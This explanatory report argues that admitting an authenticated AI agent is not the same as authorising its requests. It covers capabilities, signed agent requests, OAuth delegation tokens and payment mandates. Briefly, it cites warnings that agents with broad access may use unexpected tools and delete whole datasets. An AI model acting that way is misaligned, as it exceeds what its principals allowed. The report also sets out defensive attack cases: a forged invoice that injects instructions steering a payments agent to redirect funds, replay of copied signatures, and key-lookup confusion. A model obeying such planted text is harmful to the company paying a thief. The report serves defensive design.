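# Treating agent admission as authorisation: how a service can admit a compromised, over-scoped or unattended agent

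## The difference between admitting an agent and permitting its action

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions on other systems. People use agents to shop, answer customers, write and deploy code, and keep accounts. The agent sends its requests to a service, which is the website, interface or application that can carry them out or refuse them. A service usually begins by checking who sent the request. The failure discussed here occurs when the service then treats a passed check as permission for whatever the agent asks.

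For example, a company runs a bookkeeping agent that enters invoices and matches them to payments. The agent connects to the company's payments service, presents a valid key, and asks the service to replace the bank account number on file for a timber supplier. The key is genuine and nobody is impersonating the agent. The finance manager may have ordered the change after a phone call with the supplier. Or the agent may have picked up the new number from a forged invoice, in which case the next payment goes to a thief. The identity check gives the same result in both cases because it only establishes who sent the request. The service still has to determine whether the change is permitted.

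The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The key is a credential, which is anything an agent presents to be recognised, such as a token, a signature or a signed-in session. Authentication, or the identity check, establishes who or what sent the request. The service usually then uses that result to make a further decision, admission, which is to deal with this agent at all. Delegation is the principal's grant of part of its own authority to the agent, in this case to enter invoices and match payments, and it happened earlier and elsewhere. Authorisation is the decision that this agent may carry out this action, on this object, now. When the request about the timber supplier arrives, the service has authenticated and admitted the agent but has not begun to decide whether to authorise the action.

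### The missing premise

Written out, the faulty inference has two steps:

1. This request comes from agent A, which the service has authenticated and admitted.
2. Therefore A may do what the request asks.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only with the unstated premise that A may do anything it asks for. The delegation does not supply that premise, because the company delegated authority to the bookkeeping agent only for invoices and payments, and a bank account number is neither. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, make the logical point that authentication or delegation may be necessary for authorisation, but neither implies that a concrete request is authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point in practical terms, that an agent can hold a valid token and still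 lack the delegated authority for a request.

Admission and authorisation are easy to confuse because in some systems they amount to the same thing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes "all-or-nothing" systems, which isolate users from one another, apart from some public libraries open to everyone. Once such a system knows who a user is, it has nothing left to decide. Someone signed in to a private mailbox today is in nearly the same position. But when people with unequal authority share a system, it must also decide what each of them may do. In the paper's example, an airline lets a reservation clerk make and cancel bookings but not print a passenger list, so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management. The clerk, like the bookkeeping agent, is properly signed in the whole time.

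Authorisation can also leave open whether an action should go ahead. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has a valid delegated right to issue refunds up to a set amount and asks to issue one below it. Ordinary access rules allow the refund, but they do not settle whether it needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether the company has suspended refunds at the time. This is partly a disagreement about where authorisation ends. If the service's operators know about the suspension, they can write it into the rule. It is then part of authorisation as defined above, because that decision includes whether the action is allowed now. The principal remains responsible for judging whether a permitted refund is wise.

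### Least privilege and checking every access

The distinction is an old one in computer security. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper has separate entries for "authenticate" and "authorize". Its terms differ slightly from those used here. A principal in the paper is any entity that can hold permissions, which would include the agent itself, and to authorise is to make a standing grant, whereas in this report it is to decide a particular request. The paper also sets out eight design principles, and most later work on the subject relies on two of them.

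Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with only the privileges needed to complete the job. It limits the damage from an accident or error. A bookkeeping agent whose job never involves supplier bank details should have no power to change them, so that it cannot carry out a request to do so in the forged invoice.

Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The identity check is therefore an input to the authority check and can't replace it. They also distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because the authority may have changed since. A service that treats admission as permission does something worse, because the result it remembers only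 established that the agent could be admitted, not that it had authority for the action.

Under a third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, if nobody thought about supplier bank accounts when writing the rules, the service refuses requests involving them. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody complains about, while a mistake in one that lists what to forbid tends to let access through and may go unnoticed in normal use. They offered all eight principles as warnings of where to look for trouble, not as absolute rules.

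### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Checking every access is still not enough if the service checks the wrong party. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, sat in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
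2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file, (SYSX)STAT. To make that possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", under which a program could write to files in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL.
4. A user came to know that name, and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
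5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler held the licence and opened the file. Debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system correctly identified the compiler as the requesting program and confirmed that it could write in SYSX. No check covered the user who had picked the file. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler ran with authority from both the user who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. This explains the term "confused deputy", which means a program that uses one party's authority on an object chosen by another without checking that the authority and the object belong together.

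Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want a file there, and the name SYSX had not existed when the programmers wrote that part of the code. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file. The engineers did add a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some of the authority involved had nothing to do with files.

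Under least privilege, a licence for the statistics file alone would have saved the billing records. But as Hardy pointed out, a user could then have named the statistics file and ruined that instead. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) shows the difficulty more plainly in a simplified retelling, where the compiler can write to the billing file because recording bills there is part of its job. It has only the privileges its job requires, yet the user still destroys the file. Narrow grants reduce the damage a confused program can do, but a user can still trick it into misusing the access it has.

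Hardy called his story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. He also worked for Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS used the remedy he recommended, so his claim that systems built on this remedy usually turned out smaller than conventional ones calls for some caution. His employment and the changed details matter less for the fault he described, which anyone can work through on paper.

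### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler had ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that its user exercises but does not select. They compare it to a world with doors and no keys, where a door opens if it "deems the person worthy". Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program names a file and the request succeeds or fails without the program indicating which of its rights it means to use. A signed-in web session works in much the same way, and a browser agent working inside one can become a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

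The remedy is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls an "unforgeable ticket" because presenting it proves that the presenter may have access to the object it names. A capability both designates an object and carries the right to use it, whereas a file name only designates it. In Hardy's version, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output's destination. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, so the attack could not begin and the compiler would never need to inspect a name.

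Under this scheme, the agent in the payments service would hold a ticket for entering invoices in the ledger. It would need a different ticket to change the supplier's account number, and could get one only from someone who already had the right to make that change. The forged invoice might contain the new number, and even the text of a request to change it, but it would not contain the ticket needed to make the change.

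Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. To stay safe, a program has to keep track of what each capability is for. Conventional programs can do this through careful coding, but it is much harder for an agent.

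### Why agents strain the inference

A conventional program follows the steps fixed in its code, so a reviewer can read them and work out what kinds of request the program will make. An operator who authenticates a program after such a review nearly has the missing premise, because knowing which program sent a request makes it much easier to predict what the request will be. The review does not fully supply that premise, because code that was correct when reviewed can become wrong later. By Hardy's account, the compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence.

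An agent chooses its own steps. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, two identity specialists warn that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal, and that with broad access they may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, attribute this unpredictability to the model, which may respond differently to the same input. A credential can therefore confirm the agent's identity but not its next action. This makes least privilege hard to apply, because nobody can list in advance the privileges a job will need if its steps haven't been chosen yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks for public comment on this problem. The paper also excludes from the project's initial work agents from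 untrusted outside sources, which a public-facing service has most reason to worry about. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

An agent's choice to act therefore doesn't authorise the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats a model's choice to call a tool, meaning a function of another system, as a proposal. The surrounding system must still decide whether to authorise the call.

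Agents also read text written by strangers. Hardy's user could give the compiler only a file name, but someone who writes to an agent can give it a plan. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something like an invoice, an email or a web page, and the model reads it and follows it as if it were an instruction. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can do this without changing the underlying model. The agent's key also stays valid, so the identity check doesn't detect the attack. The advice to remember what each key is for is hard to follow here too, because the model takes in the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as the same kind of text and can mistake one for the other.

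Agents also outlast the session that started them. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for agent identity, lets an agent keep one identity across many logins, credentials and running copies, and therefore separates identity, authentication and authority into three layers. Otsuka and colleagues stress that an agent may by default have no lasting memory from one interaction to the next. This combination is a problem for a service that relies on recognising agents, because an agent can keep the same name from March to June while its instructions and tools change, and have no record of the task for which the service first admitted it.

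According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents mostly use authorisation protocols designed for web applications and human users, but they have recently become able to assign permissions to themselves and to other agents. When a person was at the keyboard, the sender of a request was usually also the party whose wishes counted, so a service could treat the two as one with little risk. This reasoning is based on how agents work, so it shows why treating admission as authorisation is unsafe, but not how often real services do it.

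### Compromised, over-scoped and unattended agents

A service can be wrong to obey an agent that has passed its identity check, and the request about the timber supplier could go wrong in three ways. A compromised agent has a credential or behaviour that someone other than its principal controls, as when whoever forged the invoice is using it to steer the bookkeeping agent. An over-scoped agent holds or uses more authority than its principal delegated for the task. For example, the company wanted invoices entered, but the key it issued also covers supplier records. An unattended agent has no current principal who stands behind its action, perhaps because the company has moved its bookkeeping to another firm and nobody switched the old agent off.

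An agent is unattended when no principal stands behind its delegation and answers for what it does, even if someone is supervising it. If an agent enters invoices while everyone at the company is asleep, it is unsupervised, but the company still stands behind the delegation and will answer for the entries. Booth and colleagues include limited human supervision in their definition of an agent, so a service that refused every unsupervised agent would refuse nearly all of them. A supervised agent can still lack a principal. Operations staff may follow an agent's every step on a dashboard for months after the department that started it has closed, even though none of them can say for whom it is still paying invoices.

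## Checking what a credential proves

Someone who runs or audits a service needs to know what its identity check has established before deciding what else to check, and that depends on the credential. Five things about any agent are relevant: its operator (whoever runs its software), its principal, its task, its state (such as whether it is now following instructions in a forged invoice), and whether it has permission for the action it requests. No credential in common use establishes all five, and most establish only one or two.

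The bookkeeping agent could present several kinds of credential to the payments service. The simplest is an API key, a long random string that the service issues to the company. The service treats any program that sends the key as the company's. If the agent, a reporting script and a contractor's laptop all use the same key, the service cannot tell them apart.

An agent that works in a browser may have no credential of its own. When a finance manager signs in, for example, the service gives her browser a login cookie, and the agent's requests then carry that cookie. The service attributes those requests to her and may not detect that an agent is involved.

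OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. An authorisation server asks the finance manager for consent, then issues the program an access token with a scope, such as editing suppliers. From the token, the service can tell which user consented, which program received it and what it covers. This comes closer to showing permission than an API key does, but a token for editing suppliers usually covers every supplier and every edit, including the one in the forged invoice. The server can also issue a token to a program without involving a user, in which case the service can identify the program but not whom it is acting for. Some tokens name both the user and the agent, which helps establish delegation.

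Programs inside a company often identify each other by workload certificates. The company's certificate authority gives a running program a file that ties a public key to the program's name, and when the program connects, it proves that it holds the matching private key. Some authorities check which software is running, and on which machine, before they issue the certificate. Such a certificate shows more about the agent's state than the other credentials do, but an agent running the right software can still be acting on the forged invoice.

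Finally, an agent can sign each web request with a private key and publish the public key where any service can find it.

| Credential | A valid check establishes | Operator | Principal | Task | State of the agent | Permission for the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender has a secret issued to a certain account | Presumed to be the account holder | Presumed to be the account holder | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, beyond any limits set on the key |
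| Signed-in session | The sender has the cookie from a user's login | Unknown; the agent may be invisible | The user, if the user started the agent | Unknown | Unknown | Only what the user may do, not what the user delegated |
| OAuth token issued for a user | A user consented to this program and this scope | The registered program's owner, usually | The user who consented | Only as far as the scope describes it | Unknown | The kind of action, seldom the particular one |
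| OAuth token issued to the software | The authorisation server recognised this program | The registered program's owner, usually | Unknown | Only as far as the scope describes it | Unknown | The kind of action, seldom the particular one |
| Workload certificate | The sender has the private key for a named program | The organisation behind the certificate authority | Unknown | Unknown | At most, which software was running at issue | Unknown |
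| Signed web request | Someone with a key from a certain web address signed parts of the request | A web address, not the party behind it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An API key, a cookie and an ordinary OAuth token all work for anyone who copies them. Certificates and signatures rely on a private key that the holder never sends, so the key is harder to steal. But a thief can still do a lot with a copied signature, depending on which parts of the request it covers.

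### How a service checks a signed request

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a scheme for signing agents' requests that is better known as Web Bot Auth. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, and Sandor Major at Google. Their text is a working-group draft of September 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It remains a work in progress and expires in March 2027. It applies the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures*, a finished standard for signing parts of a web message, to automated traffic. In the usual case the scheme works as follows:

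1. The operator creates a private key and a public key. It keeps the first and publishes the second in a directory, a file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent composes a request and chooses which parts to sign. These are the covered components, and they must include at least the name of the site or the full address of the page.
3. The agent signs these parts and adds three headers, which are lines of information that precede the request's content. Signature-Agent contains the web address that leads to the keys. Signature-Input lists the covered components, the signature's creation and expiry times, and an identifier computed from the key. Signature contains the signature itself.
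4. The service takes the address from Signature-Agent and fetches the directory, unless it already has a current copy.
5. The service picks the key with the right identifier, reconstructs the signed text from the request as it arrived, and checks the signature against that text.

If the check succeeds, the service has an address and a key published there. It recognises the agent by the address, so it will still recognise the agent after the operator replaces its keys. Until the service has connected the key to the address, the address is only a claim, because the sender can write anything in the header. Meunier and Major forbid services to apply any policy to an address before making that connection.

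The service also has to look up the address and the key together. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own site and sends one request with that site's address in Signature-Agent, and the service stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but puts a well-known search company's address in Signature-Agent. If the service looks up keys by identifier alone, it finds the stored key, verifies the signature and attributes the request to the search company. Meunier and Major point out that the company can neither detect nor stop this. The service never fetches the company's directory, so changing the keys there has no effect.

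Sometimes the check is inconclusive, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major want services to keep such "unverified" requests apart from both verified and invalid ones. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none.

A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with a key from that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". They leave those questions to the service's policy and put delegation outside the scheme. In one of their examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser, and the agent and the browser both sign. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act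 for it.

### Reusing a copied signature

Meunier and Major include a sample signed request for one page on an example site. The signature lasts about 3 hours and 5 minutes, well under the 24 hours they recommend as a maximum. It covers the site's name and the Signature-Agent header. It doesn't cover the method (such as GET for reading or POST for submitting), the path, which identifies the page on the site, or the body, which holds any content the sender submits.

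Someone who copies the three headers can reuse them at the same site, with any method, path and body, until the signature expires. The copy doesn't work at another site because the signature covers the site's name. Encryption protects the headers in transit, but according to the IETF standard, anyone with access to the message can read the signature. That could include the operator of a proxy between the agent and the service, or an employee who can open a log of full requests.

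If the bookkeeping agent used such a signature to read a list of invoices, someone with the log could, without the private key, attach the same headers to a POST request that replaces the timber supplier's account number. The service would find the signature valid and attribute the request to the agent's address. If the service then authorised the request because it recognised the agent, the change would go through.

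The agent can prevent most of this by signing more of the request.

| What the signature covers | What a copy can still do before expiry |
|---|---|
| Site only | Send any method, path and body to that site |
| Site and method | Send any path and body with the same method, so a signature for reading cannot serve for submitting |
| Site, method and path | Send any body, and any query string (the part of an address after the question mark), to the same path |
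| Site, method, path, query and body digest | Repeat the same request |

The standard has no component for the body, so the agent has to add a header containing a digest of the body and sign that header. A digest is a short value computed from the body that changes when the body does. The service has to recompute the digest from the body it received and compare it with the header. If it checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the body and leave the digest header unchanged.

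The service must also act on the same values that the agent signed. The IETF standard describes how this can fail when web software merges parameters from the query string with those from a submitted form. An attacker can leave a signed account number in the query string and put a different, unsigned one in the form, which the software may use instead. The standard advises signing the request's content as well as the query string.

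Meunier and Major make these additions optional. They reason that most automated traffic consists of GET requests, and that a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold a whole body in memory before sending it. That reasoning suits a crawler that only reads pages, but an agent that pays bills often sends requests with bodies. UCP, a commerce protocol, uses the same base standard with a body digest, and its documentation lists replay to a different method or path among the attacks UCP protects against.

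Even a signature that covers the whole request does not prevent a replay, in which the same request is sent again. This is harmful if the request pays an invoice, though not if it only reads one. The usual defence is a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once. The service remembers each nonce and refuses any later request that contains it. In March 2026, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* recommended that agents include a nonce. The September draft adds no requirement and refers readers to the base standard, but it warns that if a service loses its record of past nonces, a valid signature is not evidence that replay detection worked.

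Another defence would tie each signature to the encrypted connection that carried it, so that a copy sent over a different connection would fail. Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, proposed a way to do this on an IETF mailing list. He wrote that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the existing mechanism might not be secure enough for its use case.

Some signatures in use last much longer than the sample. The online shop platform Shopify lets merchants generate a signature for their shop and copy it into an outside tool. Lumar gives customers of its website crawler instructions for doing this. According to PowerMapper's *403 Forbidden or 429 Rate Limited in Shopify*, these signatures last 30 days by default and 90 at most. One merchant's developer posted the headers of such a signature, with the secret parts removed, on Shopify's forum in *The new signature header to prevent 429 doesn't work for add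 to cart ajax call*. The signature covers only the site and the Signature-Agent header, and its creation and expiry times are 7,776,000 seconds (exactly 90 days) apart.

Meunier and Major forbid using a precomputed signature as a long-lived access credential and advise against copying one into third-party tools. Shopify's arrangement spares merchants from running signing software, but the resulting signature works much like an API key for one site. Anyone who gets it from the third-party tool can pose as the merchant's crawler for the rest of the three months. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* guide recommends short expiry times and notes that a minute is often enough.

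A service can also lengthen the window by checking one signature and then issuing a cookie for later requests, which saves computing time. The agent might have signed a request to read one price list, but the cookie might work across the whole site for a week. Meunier and Major propose that the cookie last no longer than the signature and apply to nothing beyond the components the signature covered.

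### What recognition is good for

A scheme that only identifies agents is still useful, because a public website deals with many agents it has never encountered before. Meunier and Major wanted a scheme that needs no earlier relationship between agent and website, and the older methods do this poorly. Many agents give their name in the User-Agent header, but anyone can put another agent's name there. Others publish lists of their network addresses, but an agent on rented cloud servers shares its provider's addresses, so it has little evidence that they are its own. An agent could also agree on a secret with every website it visits, but that works for a few partners, not for the whole web.

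Signatures let a website recognise an agent on its first visit and know on the second that it is dealing with the same party. This is enough to set a rate limit for that agent, block it if it misbehaves, or group its requests in a log for an audit. Meunier and Major list eight uses that their working group has discussed, six of which need only the address. Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* describes one use in practice, where agents that sign can qualify for higher rate limits and those that don't get the strictest ones. Signatures also help protect an honest operator's reputation, because nobody without its key can create a fresh signature in its name.

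Leaving permissions out of the signature also makes the scheme easier to adopt. If signatures included them, every website and operator would have to agree beforehand on what each permission means. A shop, a newspaper and a payments service need very different permissions, but all three can use an address to recognise a visitor.

Protection against abuse is weaker. Meunier and Major concede that an agent can drop one address and set up another, and that they designed the scheme for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. If a website blocks a bad address, the same operator may return under a new one. Admitting only trusted addresses is safer, and many services do this using a list that somebody else maintains.

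### From verified identity to permission

Such a list has to start from a description of each agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which an operator states its agent's name, contacts, purpose and expected request rate. It also proposes registries that collect the addresses of these cards. The operator writes its own card, and nearly every field is optional. A signature on the card can show who wrote it, but not whether the stated purpose is true. The proposal warns that malicious actors may enter properties that aren't theirs.

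Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly, by signature or by an older method, and not to abuse its access, which includes obeying a site's rules for crawlers and keeping to reasonable request rates. Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare removes a service from its "global allowlist" for breaches such as letting an attacker take over the service's network addresses. Removal comes after the breach, so a compromised agent can stay on the list until somebody notices.

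These conditions concern a bot's general conduct, so they help a service decide whether to admit the bot but are little help in judging whether a customer wants a particular order. Yet the same list can include both a search crawler and an agent that completes purchases, because one of Cloudflare's categories covers checkout and other transactions on behalf of users.

One entry on the list can also cover many users. Lee's *The age of agents* introduced Cloudflare's "signed agents", which end users direct while the platform running them signs their requests. The first group included ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, a company that rents out remote browsers. Suppose the bookkeeping agent runs on such a platform, and the person who forged the invoice opens an account there too. Both agents' requests can then arrive with valid signatures from the same address. Cloudflare calls this problem "transitive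 trust". A website may trust the platform's operator without trusting every user behind it. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that would carry information about the end user.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a website. In November 2025 AWS (2025) announced that the firewall would by default admit AI agents whose signatures it had verified. According to the AWS documentation, one rule blocks AI bots, including those that AWS has verified by other means, but the rule does not apply to requests that the firewall has labelled as having a verified signature. The firewall is more cautious about bots that end users may be invoking directly, and its rules handle them like unverified bots even when it recognises them.

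Zuplo's *Web Bot Auth Policy* describes the same logic for an API gateway, the software through which outside programs reach a company's systems. The policy looks for signature headers, verifies them, and extracts the bot's identity. It then allows or blocks the request based on whether the bot is on a list of allowed bots, without checking what the request would do.

The firewall and the gateway control admission, which may be enough for a public web page. Any visitor may read the page, so the site's operator only has to decide whether to admit this reader and how often. Both products also leave the application free to apply its own rules, but the people who run it may mistakenly assume that the filter has already authorised the request. In the scheme that AWS described in June 2026, "verified" means that a signature or a documented range of network addresses has confirmed the agent's identity,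 but the word is easily mistaken for a judgement on the request.

A service can use the list without making this mistake if it limits what an agent can do just because it is recognised. The payments service could let any verified agent read its public help pages, but ignore the verified label when a request would change a supplier's account number. AWS labels bots by name and category, and for agents on one of its own platforms it adds a label that distinguishes the customer accounts behind them. Operators can use these labels to write separate rules, although even the account label identifies only whose agent it is.

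Shopify may already make a distinction of this kind. The developer who posted the 90-day signature complained that it opened other pages of the shop, but a request to add an item to the cart still returned the error for too many requests. One bug report isn't enough to tell whether Shopify intended this. In another forum post, *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*, a crawler's operator reported that all 28 of its Shopify sources worked from a home connection and none worked from an Oracle data centre, even with the same identity and signing key. Shopify evidently considered something besides the signature, but a server's location is no better evidence of permission than the signature is.

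## Establishing whom the agent acts for and what was delegated

Once the payments service has recognised the bookkeeping agent, it needs evidence of what, if anything, the company delegated to the agent. The agent's own report is weak evidence, because if the agent has read the forged invoice, it may say that the company wants the timber supplier's account number changed. The evidence has to come from the principal, or from an authorisation server that the service trusts to have dealt with the principal.

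### Impersonation and delegation

Many agents present no evidence of delegation because they appear to be the user, as when an agent works in the finance manager's signed-in browser or has her password. *RFC 8693*, the IETF's standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent has the user's rights within a certain context, and nobody who receives its token can tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it acts as the user's representative.

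When an agent impersonates its user, the service cannot tell whether the user delegated the power the agent is using, which is the most important question for the service. The finance manager is allowed to change suppliers' account numbers, so a request in her name passes the payments service's rules. The request does not show that an agent sent it, so the service does not check whether she delegated that power. If the next payment goes to a thief, the log records the change as hers, and she cannot use it to prove that the agent made it.

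According to NIST, people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. An agent that runs in someone's account on a local computer also impersonates that person. The problem is hardest for consumer services, which have little or no control over how an agent identifies itself and may struggle to tell it from a human. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) argue that delegation should replace impersonation, so that an agent proves the scope of its authority and remains distinguishable from the user.

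Jones and colleagues note that a token can restrict an impersonating agent to certain rights, to a set period or even to a single use. A one-hour token for reading invoices, even one in the finance manager's name, does far less harm than a password. The service can enforce those limits, but it can't apply a stricter rule to the agent than to her, because it can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers.

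Delegation can reduce privacy, since every service that receives the token may learn who is behind the agent. Flanagan (2026) raises this in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after an IETF meeting where identifying agents was a recurring theme. She asks why anyone wants to identify agents at all, and how doing so affects the people they represent. The token-exchange standard partly addresses these questions: deployments should include only the data they need, which may mean using a pseudonym for the user. The payments service has to know which company it is dealing with, but a shop that sells the company a box of screws may not need the finance manager's name.

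### A token that names the user and the agent

Token exchange produces a credential in which both parties are visible. Suppose the company now also wants the bookkeeping agent to pay invoices.

1. The finance manager signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token about her, the subject token.
2. The agent obtains a token about itself, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server, and indicates at which service it wants to use the result and with what scope.
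4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this user. The subject token can help, because it may contain a "may_act" claim that identifies a party eligible to act for her.
5. The server issues a new token for the payments service.

A simplified version of the new token's contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payments-service",
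  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "bookkeeping-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices.pay",
  "exp": 1796126400
}
```

The "iss" line identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. "sub" identifies the user, here the finance manager, and "act" identifies the agent acting for her. The last line gives the expiry time, noon UTC on 1 December 2026. The authorisation server normally signs the token. The finance manager and the agent sign nothing in it, so the payments service depends on the server having checked that she agreed.

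To identify the agent, a service has to require the "act" claim. The standard requires a subject token in every exchange but makes the actor token optional, and an exchange without an actor token can only result in impersonation. Even when a request includes both tokens, the authorisation server decides whether the new token identifies both parties.

Under the standard, a request that lists two scopes and two services covers both scopes at both services, so it can include permissions the agent doesn't need. For example, if the agent needs to read the company's ledger and pay invoices at the payments service, a combined request also covers reading at the payments service and paying from the ledger. Two separate exchanges avoid this.

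When one agent passes work to another, the server can nest one "act" claim inside another, with the current agent outermost and the earliest one deepest. Jones and colleagues forbid services to use the earlier agents in access decisions; they are included only for information. An "act" claim also contains only the agent's identity. A service can therefore learn from a nested token that the work passed through a scheduling agent, but not what that agent had permission to delegate.

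The claim also does not have to show what kind of party the actor is. In the standard's example, the actor is "admin@example.com", which could be a person or a program. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF, points out that existing standards define no consistent way to classify delegated actors or to represent them across different kinds of token. Until one exists, a service has to agree with each authorisation server on how to mark an actor as an agent.

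### A description of the permitted transaction

The scope in the token above, "invoices.pay", covers every invoice. NIST traces a further standard, Rich Authorization Requests, to concern about scopes that are fixed and coarse. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published it in 2023 as RFC 9396. It replaces or supplements the scope with a structured description of what the user is to approve:

```json
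"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice_payment",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "invoice": "T-118",
    "payee": "timber-supplier",
    "account": "on-file",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" }
  }
]
```

The standard defines the outer structure and a few common fields, such as "actions". Each service defines its own types and their fields, so the payments service defines "invoice_payment" and most of the lines under it. An authorisation server must refuse a type it doesn't know, so a description it can't interpret grants nothing. This follows the fail-safe default from Saltzer and Schroeder's list.

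The agent's software sends the description to the authorisation server, which shows it to the finance manager. She approves a payment of up to €500 to the timber supplier, rather than a broad permission such as "manage payments", and the server attaches the approved details to the token. If the request travels through her browser, someone could alter the figures on the way, so the standard calls for the software to sign the request or send it directly to the server where this is a concern. The server signs the finished token, including the details she approved, but she only clicks a button and doesn't sign anything with a key of her own.

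The same token can include an "act" claim, which lets the payments service identify who is acting, for whom, and for which transaction. The description doesn't cover a request to replace the supplier's account number. Someone first has to translate the finance manager's instruction into these fields, and the service still has to compare each request with the description when it arrives.

### A purchase that the buyer has signed

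With both of these tokens, the service relies on an authorisation server to report what the user agreed to. A purchase mandate instead records that agreement with the buyer's own signature. Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with different mandates for present and absent buyers. The names and fields below come from that version, and a shop should check them against the release its payment partner uses.

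When the buyer is present, the agent puts together a cart and the merchant signs it, committing to those goods at that price. The buyer then approves the cart and the payment on her own device with a key that the device protects, which gives the merchant her signature on that specific purchase.

If the buyer will be absent, she signs an intent mandate in advance. A simplified one for the company's timber might contain:

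```json
{
  "natural_language_description": "Oak boards, 20 mm, up to EUR 500 delivered",
  "merchants": ["timber-supplier"],
  "requires_refundability": true,
  "user_cart_confirmation_required": false,
  "intent_expiry": "2026-12-18T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The agent can now buy without asking the buyer again until the mandate expires. A merchant who doubts that an offer fits can still require her to come back and confirm. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

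The buyer's signature supports much less in the second case, because she never saw the cart. She signed a description, partly in ordinary English, and somebody has to judge whether the cart fits it. A program can check the merchant and the expiry date, but the price limit exists only in a sentence. If the timber supplier offers boards at €480 plus €60 for delivery, a careful reader would see that "delivered" includes the delivery charge and reject the offer, but an agent might miss this and accept.

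| Evidence | Who signs it | What a valid check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in the user's name only | The authorisation server | The server granted the user's rights within a scope | Whether an agent is involved at all |
| Token with "sub" and "act" | The authorisation server | The server accepted that this agent may act for this user within a scope | Which particular transaction the user had in mind |
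| Token with transaction details | The authorisation server, after the user approves | The server recorded the user's approval of this description | Whether the user understood it |
| Cart approved by a buyer who is present | The merchant, then the buyer | Someone with the buyer's key approved these goods at this price | Whether the buyer read it |
| Intent mandate for an absent buyer | The buyer | Someone with the buyer's key approved a description in advance | Whether this cart fits the description |

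### Passing authority along a chain

The bookkeeping agent may hand part of its job to another agent, such as one that specialises in bank transfers. Attenuation is the rule that each further delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. If S₀ is the set of actions the company permits to the bookkeeping agent, and S₁ is the set the bookkeeping agent passes on, then every action in S₁ must also be in S₀ (S₁ ⊆ S₀). If each later delegation follows the same rule, no agent down the chain can hold a permission that the company didn't grant at the start.

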